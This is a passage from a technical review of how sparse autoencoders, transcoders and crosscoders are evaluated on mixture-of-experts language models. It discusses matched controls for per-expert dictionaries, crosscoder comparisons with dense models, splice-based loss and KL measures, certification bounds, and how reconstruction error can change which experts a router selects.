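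Their reconstruction results are harder to assess. Scale SAE had 37 to 43% less error than the next best design at L0 values from 32 to 128. But to equalise computation, they gave the TopK dictionary only 768 features, the same as the number of dimensions in GPT-2's residual stream, while Scale SAE had 24,576. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how Scale SAE would perform against a TopK dictionary of ordinary width.

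The two groups of researchers also disagree about Switch SAE. Xu and colleagues found that a version with 32 groups and 24,576 features did no better than their 768-feature TopK dictionary, and they attribute this to redundancy. Mudide and colleagues tested a Switch SAE with the same numbers of groups and features, at the same layer and with training text from the same source, and found that it did only slightly worse than a 24,576-feature TopK dictionary. Near-duplicates making up 5 or 10% of the features could hardly cancel a 32-fold advantage in width, so differences in training seem a more likely explanation.

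Neither study is evidence about MoE language models, because GPT-2 has no experts. The groups in a Switch or Scale SAE come from a router trained to reduce reconstruction error, so they need not correspond to anything the language model computes. The per-expert dictionaries of Bistras and Johnson have a similar structure, but they reuse the language model's own routing decisions.

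## Reconstruction tests with matched controls

An explained variance of 0.518 is hard to interpret by itself, because several design choices can raise it without improving the dictionary's features. A higher L0 provides more terms to fit each activation, and a greater width provides more directions to choose from. According to the formula from Gao and colleagues, raising both lowers the error considerably, even when the method stays the same.

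Dictionaries divided into groups are harder to match with a control, because the encoder scores only some of their features, the candidates, at each token. Such a dictionary may have a width of 65,536 features but only 4,096 candidates for any one token. An ordinary dictionary of 4,096 features has fewer parameters, while one of 65,536 features has more candidates at each token. A fair test therefore needs several controls that between them match width, number of candidates, parameters and L0. Bistras and Johnson built such controls for an MoE model.

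### A dictionary for each expert

The NR-SAE dictionary encodes expert outputs from block 15 of the 30 in Gemma 4 26B-A4B. It gives each of the block's 128 routed experts its own bank of 512 features, which is used only when the model's router selects that expert. Unlike Switch SAE, NR-SAE needs no trained router of its own.

For the expert $i$ that the router ranks in position $s$ at token $t$, the bank computes

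$$\hat{y}_{t,s} = D_i\,\text{TopK}_4\big(\text{ReLU}(E_i u_{t,s} + b_i)\big)$$

Here $E_i$ and $D_i$ are the bank's encoder and decoder, and ReLU sets negative scores to zero. In the autoencoder version, the input $u_{t,s}$ is the expert's output $y_{t,s}$. Bistras and Johnson also trained a transcoder version, in which the bank predicts the expert's output from the vector that all the routed experts receive. Each token uses eight banks, so the encoder scores 8 × 512 = 4,096 of the 65,536 stored features and keeps at most 8 × 4 = 32.

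Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_{t,s} \lVert g_{t,s}\,(y_{t,s} - \hat{y}_{t,s}) \rVert^2}{\sum_{t,s} \lVert g_{t,s}\,(y_{t,s} - \bar{y}) \rVert^2}$$

where $g_{t,s}$ is the router's weight and $\bar{y}$ is the average output over all experts. The denominator is the error from always guessing that average, so explained variance is one minus this ratio. Experts with large weights dominate the score. With the weights of 0.731 and 0.269 from the earlier example, an error of a given size on the first expert counts 7.4 times as much as on the second.

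### Three controls

All four layouts keep up to four features per selected expert and use the same loss and training budget. They differ in how they assign an expert's output to a bank. The last two columns give explained variance, averaged over three training runs.

| Layout | Bank depends on | Banks × features | Candidates per token | Weights | Reconstruction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
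| NR-SAE | expert | 128 × 512 | 4,096 | 369 million | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| Wide rank banks | router's ranking | 8 × 8,192 | 65,536 | 369 million | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| Narrow rank banks | router's ranking | 8 × 512 | 4,096 | 23 million | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| Shuffled experts | expert, reshuffled for each text | 128 × 512 | 4,096 | 369 million | 0.387 | 0.118 |

The wide rank banks group expert outputs by router rank, regardless of which expert produced them. The output of the highest-scoring expert goes to bank 1, the next to bank 2, and so on. This layout stores as many features and weights as NR-SAE and has sixteen times as many candidate features at each token, so extra capacity can't explain NR-SAE's lead over it.

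The narrow rank banks work the same way but have 4,096 candidate features per token, the same number as NR-SAE. If NR-SAE outperforms them, it can't be because it has more features to choose from at a token, but it could be because it stores sixteen times as many in total.

The shuffled control keeps NR-SAE's architecture but randomly reassigns experts to banks for each text, in both training and evaluation. Expert 76 might use bank 12 in one text and bank 90 in the next. The control matches NR-SAE in width, candidates, parameters and L0, and lacks only the stable link between expert and bank.

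NR-SAE scored highest on both tasks. Its narrowest lead in reconstruction was 0.038 (95% interval 0.035 to 0.040), over the wide rank banks, so it left about 7% less variance unexplained than they did. Its narrowest lead in prediction was 0.060, over the narrow rank banks. Its worst training run also beat the best run of every control. Each layout had only three runs, so the intervals mostly reflect variation between texts.

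The shuffled control's prediction score of 0.118 is less informative than it looks. All eight selected experts receive the same input vector, so after shuffling, nothing in the input indicates which expert's output a bank should predict. This affects the rank banks less, because the input vector largely determines which expert holds each rank.

### Whether the controls are fair

The narrow rank banks did better at prediction than the wide ones, which is surprising. A wide bank can reproduce a narrow one by leaving its extra features unused, so with enough training it should do at least as well. The wide banks probably needed more training or different settings. Bistras and Johnson used one learning-rate schedule for every layout and acknowledge that the wide banks might improve with their own tuning.

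Dividing features by rank also wastes capacity. An expert can appear at any of the eight ranks, so each bank needs its own features for that expert. If a wide bank divided its features evenly among the 128 experts, each expert would get 64 per bank, whereas NR-SAE gives each one 512. A single bank of 65,536 features for all experts and ranks would avoid this duplication, and NR-SAE's lead over it might be smaller, but none of the three controls has this design.

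The comparison also lacks an ordinary dictionary trained on the sum of the experts' outputs, which is what most users would otherwise build. Scores on separate outputs don't carry over to the sum, because errors can cancel or compound when the layer adds the outputs. For example, errors of $(0.3, 0)$ and $(-0.3, 0)$ on two weighted outputs cancel. If both errors are $(0.3, 0)$, the sum has an error of $(0.6, 0)$, and its square, 0.36, is twice the total of the two separate squares. NR-SAE could therefore do better or worse on the sum than 0.518 suggests. An ordinary dictionary could also use its 32 features wherever they help most, while NR-SAE can use at most four for any expert, however much that expert contributes.

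### How much of the lead comes free

Because each expert writes into at most 704 of the stream's 2,816 dimensions, its bank has fewer dimensions to cover than a bank shared by all the experts. NR-SAE would benefit from this even if each expert's outputs were random noise within their subspace. Bistras and Johnson haven't measured how much of NR-SAE's lead comes from this.

Differences between the experts' average outputs may add to the free gain. The loss measures variance around one average for all experts. If expert 76's outputs cluster around a different average, bank 76 can capture the difference with a single feature that is always active. Calculating how much of the variance these averages explain would check this with little compute, since it needs no dictionary.

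A control from research on dense models could help separate these explanations. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) trained MoE layers to imitate the feed-forward layers of small dense models. On real activations, the MoE layers explained more of the original layer's output variance than ordinary feed-forward imitations with the same number of active neurons. On Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, the MoE layers had no significant advantage.

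The paper also gives a theoretical reason for the difference. If every activation combines a few nearly perpendicular directions from a dictionary, an MoE layer with one neuron per expert can closely approximate any linear function of the activations. Routing can therefore use sparse structure that the covariance doesn't capture. The same control for NR-SAE would replace each expert's outputs with Gaussian noise of the same mean and covariance. If NR-SAE kept its full lead on this noise, the experts' subspaces and means would be enough to explain the lead.

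Another baseline needs no training. An expert's output is a sum of 704 terms, one per neuron, so one could keep only the four largest. Herbst and colleagues' finding that expert neurons are less polysemantic than dense ones makes this a natural comparison. It wouldn't match the dictionary exactly, because it has 704 candidates instead of 512, allows negative strengths and, in the prediction task, requires running the expert whose output it is supposed to predict. Bistras and Johnson haven't run this baseline. If four neurons per expert reached 0.518 in reconstruction, there would be little reason to train a dictionary for that purpose.

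If the goal is only good reconstruction, the expert's identity is useful whatever the reason. But a reconstruction gain that comes from subspaces would not support the claim that each expert has its own set of meaningful features. The experiment also does not show that the model's own routing is the best way to divide a dictionary. That would require comparing it with a router trained together with the banks, as in Switch SAE.

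### Training budget and evaluation text

Ten million tokens is very little training next to the billions that Gao and colleagues needed for dictionaries with half as many features. NR-SAE may learn faster than the controls without ending up better. Its lead over the wide rank banks in reconstruction was 0.028 after two million tokens, 0.037 after five million and 0.038 after ten million, so the wide banks were not catching up. But the learning rate fell for most of the run, which flattens every curve, so the trend is weak evidence of what longer training would do.

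Bistras and Johnson had also looked at the evaluation text, 250,000 tokens from web pages, while developing the rule that selects active features. They reused NR-SAE runs from that earlier experiment, whose results they knew, and ran new training only for the controls. They acknowledge that both choices could favour NR-SAE. The interval is so narrow that overfitting to these texts is unlikely to explain a lead of 0.038. A more plausible explanation is that the selection rule, which all the controls also had to use, happens to suit NR-SAE better.

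The experiment is reasonable evidence that assigning features by expert gives better reconstruction than assigning them by rank or at random, but only at one layer of one MoE model and with little training. Training NR-SAE took 10 to 16% more accelerator time than training the wide rank banks, even though it scored a sixteenth as many candidates.

### Comparing an MoE model with a dense one

Attempts to compare MoE and dense models feature by feature also rely on reconstruction. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained two five-layer language models from scratch, one MoE and one dense, with the same number of active parameters. Both models trained on about a billion tokens, split equally between scientific papers, code and simple English stories. The researchers then trained a crosscoder on the third-layer outputs of both models.

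Each crosscoder feature has a single strength at a token but two directions, one for reconstructing the MoE model's activation and one for the dense model's. The relative lengths of the two directions indicate which model the feature serves:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d^{\text{dense}} \rVert - \lVert d^{\text{MoE}} \rVert}{\max(\lVert d^{\text{dense}} \rVert, \lVert d^{\text{MoE}} \rVert)}\right)$$

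A value of 0 means the feature contributes only to the MoE model's reconstruction, 1 means it contributes only to the dense model's, and 0.5 means both directions are equally long.

The best crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance. The researchers classed 910 of its features as MoE-only ($\Delta$ below 0.3) and 3,226 as dense-only ($\Delta$ above 0.7), with 18,940 shared features in between. MoE-only features were active on more tokens than shared ones, and dense-only features on fewer. The researchers conclude that the MoE model develops more specialised representations. The activation rates, if anything, suggest the opposite, since a specialised feature should be active on few tokens. The paper also doesn't establish what the features respond to, and the 87% is hard to judge because the crosscoder's L0 isn't reported.

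The labels are also loose. A $\Delta$ of 0.3 means the dense direction is 60% as long as the MoE direction, so an "MoE-only" feature can contribute substantially to both reconstructions. In comparisons between a base model and its fine-tuned version, $\Delta$ usually clusters near 0, 0.5 and 1. This comparison showed no clear clusters, so different thresholds could give quite different counts.

A difference in activation scale between the two models could also make shared features look exclusive to one of them. If the dense model's activations were twice as large, a feature equally important to both models would have a dense direction twice as long. Its $\Delta$ would be $\frac{1}{2}(1 + \frac{1}{2}) = 0.75$, which counts as dense-only. The paper doesn't mention rescaling the activations to prevent this.

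The researchers had first tried a standard crosscoder. It classed many features as shared even though their two directions had a cosine similarity near zero, and they took this as a sign that it overestimated sharing. But low similarity is expected even for a property that both models represent. Models trained separately have little reason to represent the same property along the same coordinates, because a rotated residual stream would work equally well.

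To fix this, they designated a set of features as shared and required each one to have the same direction in both models. The high similarity of these features results from that requirement, so it is not evidence that the models share them. The requirement may also have pushed some properties into the exclusive sets because the models represent them in different directions.

### Features that only look specific to one model

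In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a dense model, and found two other ways that crosscoder training can produce false exclusivity. Both occur when crosscoders are trained with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to a feature's strength times the sum of the lengths of its two directions.

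In what they call complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a small but real contribution to one model. Suppose that a feature at strength 1 should contribute a vector of length $a$ to the base model, and the crosscoder gives it length $b$. The cost is

$$(a - b)^2 + \lambda b$$

This is lowest at $b = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.3$, any contribution below 0.15 becomes zero, so the feature looks specific to the chat model.

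In latent decoupling, a chat-only feature represents a shared property for the chat model, while other features reconstruct it for the base model. In the simplest case, the crosscoder learns one feature for each model. The penalty is $\lambda(1 + 1)$ for one shared feature with two directions of length 1 and $\lambda + \lambda$ for two separate features, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature. BatchTopK instead limits the number of active features, and two separate features count as two toward that limit, while a shared feature counts as one.

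Minder and colleagues developed a test for both problems. They take a supposedly chat-only feature and find the multiple of its chat contribution that best fits the base model's activations, then do the same for the chat model. The ratio of the base multiple to the chat multiple is near zero if the feature is specific to the chat model and near one if it is shared. Repeating the calculation separately on the reconstruction and the error distinguishes decoupling from shrinkage. By this test, most of the 3,176 features that the L1 crosscoder marked as chat-only were not specific to the chat model, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's were. The comparison of five-layer MoE and dense models used BatchTopK, which should reduce these artefacts, but didn't include this test.

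The strength of the L1 penalty also affects the number of exclusive features. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained L1 crosscoders on two layers of the dense model Pythia-1.4B. About 28% of the features were exclusive to one layer with a weak penalty, but only about 1% were with a penalty ten times as strong. A TopK crosscoder had none.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) describes a bias in the opposite direction. A feature that serves both models reduces the total error more than one that serves a single model, so a standard crosscoder tends to miss properties that only one model has. The paper's alternative reserves a set of features for each model. On synthetic data with known answers, it found more of the concepts exclusive to one model but generally produced more false positives.

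On two dense models, the standard and reserved designs both explained 0.817 of the variance. But when the researchers used a separately trained linear map to translate exclusive features into the other model, those from the reserved design were less likely to have the same effect there. The two crosscoders therefore represented the differences between the models differently, and this did not show up in explained variance. The reserved design also can't be used to determine how many features are unique to an MoE model, because the builder decides in advance how many to reserve.

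Jiralerspong and Bricken also compared gpt-oss-20b, an MoE model, with a dense 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. One "exclusive" feature, reserved for gpt-oss-20b, controlled its refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. The two models had different developers and training, so the MoE architecture may not explain the refusal feature. "Exclusive" means only that the feature's direction has no linear counterpart in the other model, which may still represent the same concept in another form.

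### How wide an MoE dictionary needs to be

The five-layer MoE model had 19,850 features, counting MoE-only and shared features, while the dense model had 22,166, counting dense-only and shared features. By this count, the MoE model had about 10% fewer features, even though it had the same number of active parameters as the dense model and more total parameters. If the number of properties a model represents grew with its total parameters, the MoE model should have had more features.

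The earlier toy-network experiments by Chaudhari and colleagues are consistent with this, because the MoE networks tended to represent at most about one property per dimension, while the dense network represented more.

These results are weak evidence that an MoE model doesn't need a wider dictionary than a dense model with the same number of active parameters. The crosscoder counts depend on thresholds and possibly on scale, and both experiments used models far smaller than Qwen3-30B-A3B, for which the Qwen team provided 131,072 features per layer. A better test would train dictionaries of several widths at the same L0 on an MoE model and a dense model, and compare how quickly reconstruction stops improving as width increases.

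### What explained variance leaves out

Higher explained variance, even in a well-controlled comparison, doesn't show that the features match the properties the model represents. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on synthetic data, where the true directions are known. Each 100-dimensional vector combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions. The most common directions appeared in about one vector in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Four types of dictionary, all with the correct width and L0, explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three, including BatchTopK, recovered only 7 to 9%. All four recovered mainly the most common directions.

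Choosing a dictionary by its reconstruction error can favour the wrong one. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) compares trained dictionaries with one built from the true directions, using synthetic data. When the L0 was lower than the true number of active properties, the trained dictionaries had a lower error than the true one because they mixed several properties into one feature. This could affect NR-SAE if an expert's output usually combines more than four properties, which nobody has established. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes mathematically that properties that overlap with many others come out weaker than they should, and some vanish.

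Explained variance also doesn't involve labels or later layers, so claims about what features mean and how the model uses them need separate tests. NR-SAE's transcoder version comes slightly closer to the model's computation because it predicts an expert's output from the expert's input. But the expert may compute that output in quite different steps from the transcoder.

The extreme activations that can dominate training can also dominate the score. If a share $w$ of the variance lies along the direction of greatest variance, the total error splits into two parts:

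$$\text{FVU} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{top}} + (1 - w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

In the dense model Qwen-2.5-7B, extreme activations put about 99.9% of the variance along one direction. Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries on this model that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

They found a related problem in *Qwen-Scope*, whose training data excluded extreme activations. At layer 7 of one model, a dictionary with an L0 of 50 had an FVU of 1.02 on all tokens, slightly worse than always guessing the mean. Without the 0.8% of tokens with the largest activations, the FVU was 0.24. At layer 18, removing a similar share of tokens raised the FVU from 0.23 to 0.33. These dictionaries have 65,536 features, a width that *Qwen-Scope* doesn't offer for its MoE models, so they must come from a dense model. We don't know whether the MoE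 dictionaries' scores are equally sensitive to removing such tokens.

Rare properties hardly affect explained variance. If a property appears at one token in 100,000 and accounts for a tenth of the variance there, it accounts for about a millionth of the total variance. A dictionary could therefore miss a rare sign of dangerous behaviour entirely with no visible change in the score.

Errors on a few tokens can greatly affect a model's predictions. Delisle and Tan trained one set of dictionaries for GPT-2 on all activations and another on all but the extreme ones. On ordinary tokens, the second set explained slightly more of the variance, 0.907 against 0.906. But when its reconstructions replaced the activations at every token, GPT-2's prediction loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for the first set.

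## Tests that put the reconstruction back into the model

Delisle and Tan obtained those GPT-2 losses by putting the dictionaries' output back into the model. This procedure, known as splicing, runs the model twice on the same text:

1. The unmodified model processes the text, and the researcher records the probabilities it gives to each possible next token at every position.
2. On the second run, the model pauses at the chosen layer. The dictionary encodes the activation $x$ at each position, and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ takes the place of $x$.
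3. The remaining layers run as usual on the reconstructions.
4. The researcher compares the two sets of predictions.

Attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, so errors at many positions can add up. The score therefore depends on which positions the researcher replaced. Not replacing the first token, where extreme activations are common, may improve the score considerably.

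### Loss recovered depends on its baseline

A model's loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Natural logarithms give the loss in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits (one nat is 1.44 bits). Loss recovered places the spliced loss on a scale between the original loss and the loss after an ablation, which destroys the activation, for instance by setting it to zero:

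$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose the original loss is 2.0 nats, the ablated loss is 12.0 and the spliced loss is 2.3. Loss recovered is $(12.0 - 2.3)/(12.0 - 2.0) = 0.97$, close to the perfect score of 1, even though the model is 0.3 nats worse. At that loss, the probability it gives to the correct token has fallen by about 26% on a typical token.

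The score is high mainly because the ablated loss, 12.0, is so large. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and guessing uniformly among them would give a loss of 10.8 nats, so the ablated model does worse than uniform guessing. Setting the whole residual stream to zero can raise the loss this much because later layers never received such an input in training. If a gentler ablation, such as substituting the mean activation, gave a loss of 5.0, the same dictionary would score 0.90.

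The baseline can also make a dictionary look worse than it is. Removing one layer's output may do little harm because the residual stream still carries everything from earlier layers. If the original loss is 2.00, the ablated loss 2.10 and the spliced loss 2.05, loss recovered is only 0.5, even though the reconstruction raises the loss by only 0.05 nats. Scores for residual-stream dictionaries are therefore not comparable with scores for dictionaries trained on an MoE layer's output. Reporting the three losses as well as the ratio would avoid most of these problems.

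### Comparing whole distributions

Loss considers only the probability of the token that came next. Suppose the original model gives three candidates probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the spliced model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the first candidate is correct. The loss is the same, but the model's second choice has changed. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence detects this because it compares the original distribution $p$ with the spliced distribution $q$ over the whole vocabulary:

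$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The KL divergence here is $0.4 \ln 4 - 0.1 \ln 4 = 0.42$ nats. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and it needs no ablation baseline. Researchers average it over positions. Because it is never negative, improvements at some tokens can't cancel damage at others, as they can when averaging the loss.

*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) measured both at eight layers of the dense model Llama-3-8B, as well as how often the two models had the same most likely token. The original model's loss was 5.29 bits. The last column is calculated from their figures, with uniform guessing (16.97 bits) as the baseline.

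| Layer | Spliced loss (bits) | KL (bits) | Same top token | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.72 | 12.05 | 0.8% | 0.11 |
| 8 | 15.15 | 11.14 | 0.0% | 0.16 |
| 12 | 12.13 | 7.70 | 14.7% | 0.41 |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.93 | 18.1% | 0.53 |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.87 | 36.2% | 0.71 |
| 24 | 7.90 | 2.96 | 46.6% | 0.78 |
| 28 | 7.84 | 3.06 | 49.6% | 0.78 |
| 30 | 6.21 | 1.11 | 67.0% | 0.92 |

At layer 30, loss recovered is 0.92, yet the spliced model's top token differs from the original model's at a third of the positions. The ranking of layers can also depend on the measure. Layer 24 has a lower KL divergence than layer 28 but agrees with the original model less often.

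These figures probably understate the quality of the dictionaries, which were designed for an L0 of 192. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal allowed only 64 active features, to match their settings for other models. Their sequences were also only 32 tokens long, so any problem at the first token affects the results more than it would in longer sequences.

Late layers have an advantage partly because an error there passes through fewer remaining layers. To separate this effect from reconstruction quality, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also compared the original and spliced models after the same number of further layers. The late dictionaries did better immediately after the splice, and their errors then grew less. The choice of layer mattered much less in GPT-2 Small.

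### What the certification framework certifies

Splicing measures damage on a sample of text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also derived a guarantee for new text, in the form of an upper bound on the original model's expected loss $R(M)$:

$$R(M) \le R(h_G) + \epsilon + \Delta\eta$$

$R(h_G)$ is the expected loss of a spliced model that may use only the features in a pool $G$, which contains every feature active on a separate calibration text. The term $\epsilon$ is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the ordinary spliced model, and $\eta$ is the probability that a new input needs a feature outside the pool. $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss. Mixing every prediction equally with a uniform guess keeps $\Delta$ finite, but it also raises the losses in the table by up to one bit.

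The proof assumes that the model, dictionary and pool are fixed in advance and that the test sequences are independent samples from the same distribution as the new text. The bound includes further terms for sampling error, so it holds with 95% confidence.

For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the three main terms are 6.21, 0.92 and 0.05 bits. With 10,000 test sequences, sampling error adds 0.75 bits, giving a bound of 7.92 bits. Bounding the model's loss directly, without the dictionary, gives 5.50 bits, so the bound that uses the dictionary is useful only as a test of the dictionary. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call the certificate "non-vacuous" if the bound is below the loss of uniform guessing, which is 16.97 bits for this model.

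That standard is very easy to meet. If splicing adds $g$ bits to the loss on nearly every sequence, $g$ enters the bound through both $R(h_G)$ and $\epsilon$. Ignoring the smaller terms, the bound is $5.29 + 2g$, which stays below 16.97 if $g$ is less than 5.84 bits. A dictionary could therefore pass even if the model's probability for the correct token fell to about a fiftieth of its original value. On the table's scale, passing requires a loss recovered of only slightly more than 0.5.

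Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tested three dense models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. They used a stricter version of the bound, with an extra penalty that makes it cover every possible pool of the same size. The chosen dictionary for each model passed, with about 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 test sequences respectively. In the separate comparison of Llama layers, the dictionaries at layer 16 and earlier could not have passed with any amount of data. When the researchers replaced the test text with random tokens, the certificates failed for all three models.

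The proof uses only the losses and the features needed, so it doesn't require a dense model. The same calculation would work for an MoE model. The loss terms would include any harm from a change of experts, but the calculation wouldn't show how much of the total harm came from that change.

### How reconstruction error changes the experts

A small change in a router's input can change which experts run, as in the earlier example with four experts. A reconstruction placed in the residual stream can change the selection at the next router and every later one. Reconstructions from a dictionary trained on expert outputs, such as NR-SAE, can change only later selections. Bistras and Johnson have not yet tested NR-SAE by splicing.

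The following example uses invented numbers for a layer that runs eight experts. The eighth-highest router score is 1.30 and the ninth-highest 1.28. If $w_8$ and $w_9$ are the two experts' rows of the router's matrix, an error $e$ in the router's input changes the gap between the scores by

$$(w_8 - w_9) \cdot e$$

Suppose $w_8 - w_9$ has length 0.5, and the model has normalised the 2,048-dimensional input to length $\sqrt{2048}$. If the reconstruction misses a share $f$ of the input's squared length, the error has length $\sqrt{2048 f}$. If the error points in a random direction, its component along any one direction is typically $\sqrt{f}$, so the gap typically changes by $0.5\sqrt{f}$.

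With $f = 0.01$, the typical change is 0.05, more than twice the gap of 0.02, and the ninth expert displaces the eighth in about 34% of such cases. With $f = 0.2$, the typical change is 0.22, and even a gap of 0.2 would reverse in about 19% of cases. So a dictionary that captures 99% of the squared length can still change which experts are selected when scores are close, and a less accurate one can do so even when the gap is larger.

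The effect of such a swap depends partly on the weight of the expert that drops out. *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average weight of 0.074 for the lowest-weighted of the eight selected experts at layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and 0.231 for the highest-weighted. If all the experts' outputs were equally long and perpendicular to each other, replacing the lowest-weighted expert would change the layer's output by a little over a quarter of its length.

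Router scores are often close enough that rounding errors change which experts are selected. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same texts with two software engines, whose results should differ only by rounding. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. When they made the second engine reuse the first engine's selections, the KL divergence between the two fell from 0.0015 to 0.00075 nats, close to the 0.00064 they measured for the dense Qwen3-8B.

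These divergences are tiny, so most swaps between nearly tied experts seem to do little harm, but the exceptions may still matter. Tokens whose probability differed between engines by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the MoE model as in the dense one. *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence* (2026) traces one case in which a small numerical difference at layer 2 changed one of the six experts selected at layer 3, and the generated text diverged a few tokens later. Dictionary errors are much larger than rounding errors and can displace experts that were not nearly tied, so they could do considerably more harm.

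### Measuring expert-selection agreement

A splice test on an MoE model should therefore also report how often the routers select the same experts as before. If $T_{\ell,t}$ is the set of $k$ experts selected at layer $\ell$ for token $t$ in the original run, and $\hat{T}_{\ell,t}$ the set in the spliced run, the agreement over $n$ tokens is

$$A_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{|T_{\ell,t} \cap \hat{T}_{\ell,t}|}{k}$$

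A token scores 0.875 if the router still selects seven of its eight original experts after the reconstruction is put back into the model. Two random selections of eight from 128 experts would score 0.0625 on average. Losing the top expert matters more than losing the eighth, so a second version of the score could add up the original router weights of the experts that remain. The runs with and without the reconstruction need to use the same engine and settings, or rounding differences will lower the score.

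No one seems to have published a measurement of whether the router selects the same experts after an SAE reconstruction replaces the original activation. The argument that reconstruction error disrupts routing therefore rests on derivation and on evidence from other kinds of disturbance. The closest evidence comes from classifiers that Lasy and colleagues trained to predict expert selection from dictionary features, but these don't show which experts the model's own router would select from the reconstruction.

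A third run could separate the harm caused by changed expert selections from the rest. It would splice in the reconstruction but force later layers to use the original experts, while letting the weights on those experts adjust. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this control in a different experiment in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*. They replaced selected experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B and measured the effect on the model's preference between two answers. Fixing later selections left the average effect 91% and 93% as large as when selections could change. But estimates based on derivatives, which assume that the model responds smoothly, became far more accurate, with the average error on the Qwen model falling from 0.055 to 0.0002. In that experiment, changes in later selections added little to the average effect of an edit but made individual effects hard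 to predict.

The score with fixed experts should not replace the ordinary one. Fixing the expert selection gives the spliced model information from the original activation that the reconstruction may have lost, so the score can overstate the dictionary's quality.

Routing agreement would also help interpret a high loss-recovered score. If the loss is almost unchanged but the router selects many different experts, the model is reaching similar predictions through different parameters. The spliced run would then be poor evidence about what the original experts do with the features. If agreement is high but the loss is still bad, routing is probably not the main problem.

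### What the reconstruction leaves out

The part of the activation that a dictionary misses could be random noise, properties it has not learned, or structure that a list of features cannot express. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to separate these possibilities in the dense models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

One study fitted a linear map that predicts the error vector $x - \hat{x}$ from the activation $x$. If a dictionary lacks a feature for a unit vector $v$, the error contains roughly $(v \cdot x)\,v$, which is linear in $x$, so a linear map should be able to predict errors caused by missing features. The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the dictionary. At the middle layers studied, wider dictionaries with the same L0 reduced the predictable part of the error, but the remainder, which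 the study calls nonlinear error, stayed about the same.

Engels and colleagues then trained a new dictionary on each part of the error. The one trained on nonlinear error left a larger fraction of variance unexplained (0.59 versus 0.54), and its features scored about five percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. This suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer properties that a better dictionary could learn, but the differences are small.

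When the researchers added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. The error is therefore not just noise, at least for these models.

A dictionary's reconstruction error depends partly on its training text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that, for the dense model Gemma-2-9B, dictionaries trained on clinical text left less error on such text than general-purpose ones, and that a larger share of the remaining error was nonlinear. The general-purpose dictionaries had apparently missed clinical properties that a dictionary of the same kind could learn.

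The calculation for the close router scores assumed that errors point in random directions, which is doubtful. Engels and colleagues report Wes Gurnee's finding that reconstruction errors raise a model's loss more than random errors of the same length. Later experiments found no such difference when they compared reconstruction errors with errors in the direction between two real activations. Real reconstruction errors may therefore disturb routers more than the calculation suggests. However, the reconstructions that Engels and colleagues studied in Gemma 2 were about 10% shorter than the originals. Uniform shrinkage just before a router would be harmless in a model like gpt-oss-20b, which normalises the vector before scoring experts.

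The same method would work on an MoE model. Researchers could add the linear and nonlinear parts back separately and measure expert-selection agreement each time to show which part contains the information the routers need.

### Matching outputs by different steps

A perfect splice score would still not show that the features match the model's own intermediate steps. Later layers receive only the sum of the features, and as the "French legal text" example showed, different sets of features can have the same sum. An SAE also leaves every layer of the model in place, so splicing it in doesn't test any explanation of how the layers compute.

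Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept the feature strengths that the dictionary had computed but assigned each one to a different, randomly chosen feature. The loss gap grew substantially in all three models, so the reconstruction depends on matching each strength to the right direction. But they point out that scrambling could also widen the gap for a dictionary whose features meant nothing to a person. They claim faithfulness only for predictive behaviour, not for the meaning or causal role of individual features.

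A transcoder replaces a layer's computation, but it may use a different method to get the same output. Suppose a layer adds two numbers by working through their digits. A transcoder could have one feature for each of the 100 pairs of single digits and output the stored answer. On text that contains only single-digit sums, the two outputs would match exactly, and both loss recovered and KL divergence would be perfect. The outputs would differ only on longer numbers, whose sums the transcoder has not stored.

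## Tests of whether explanations predict activity

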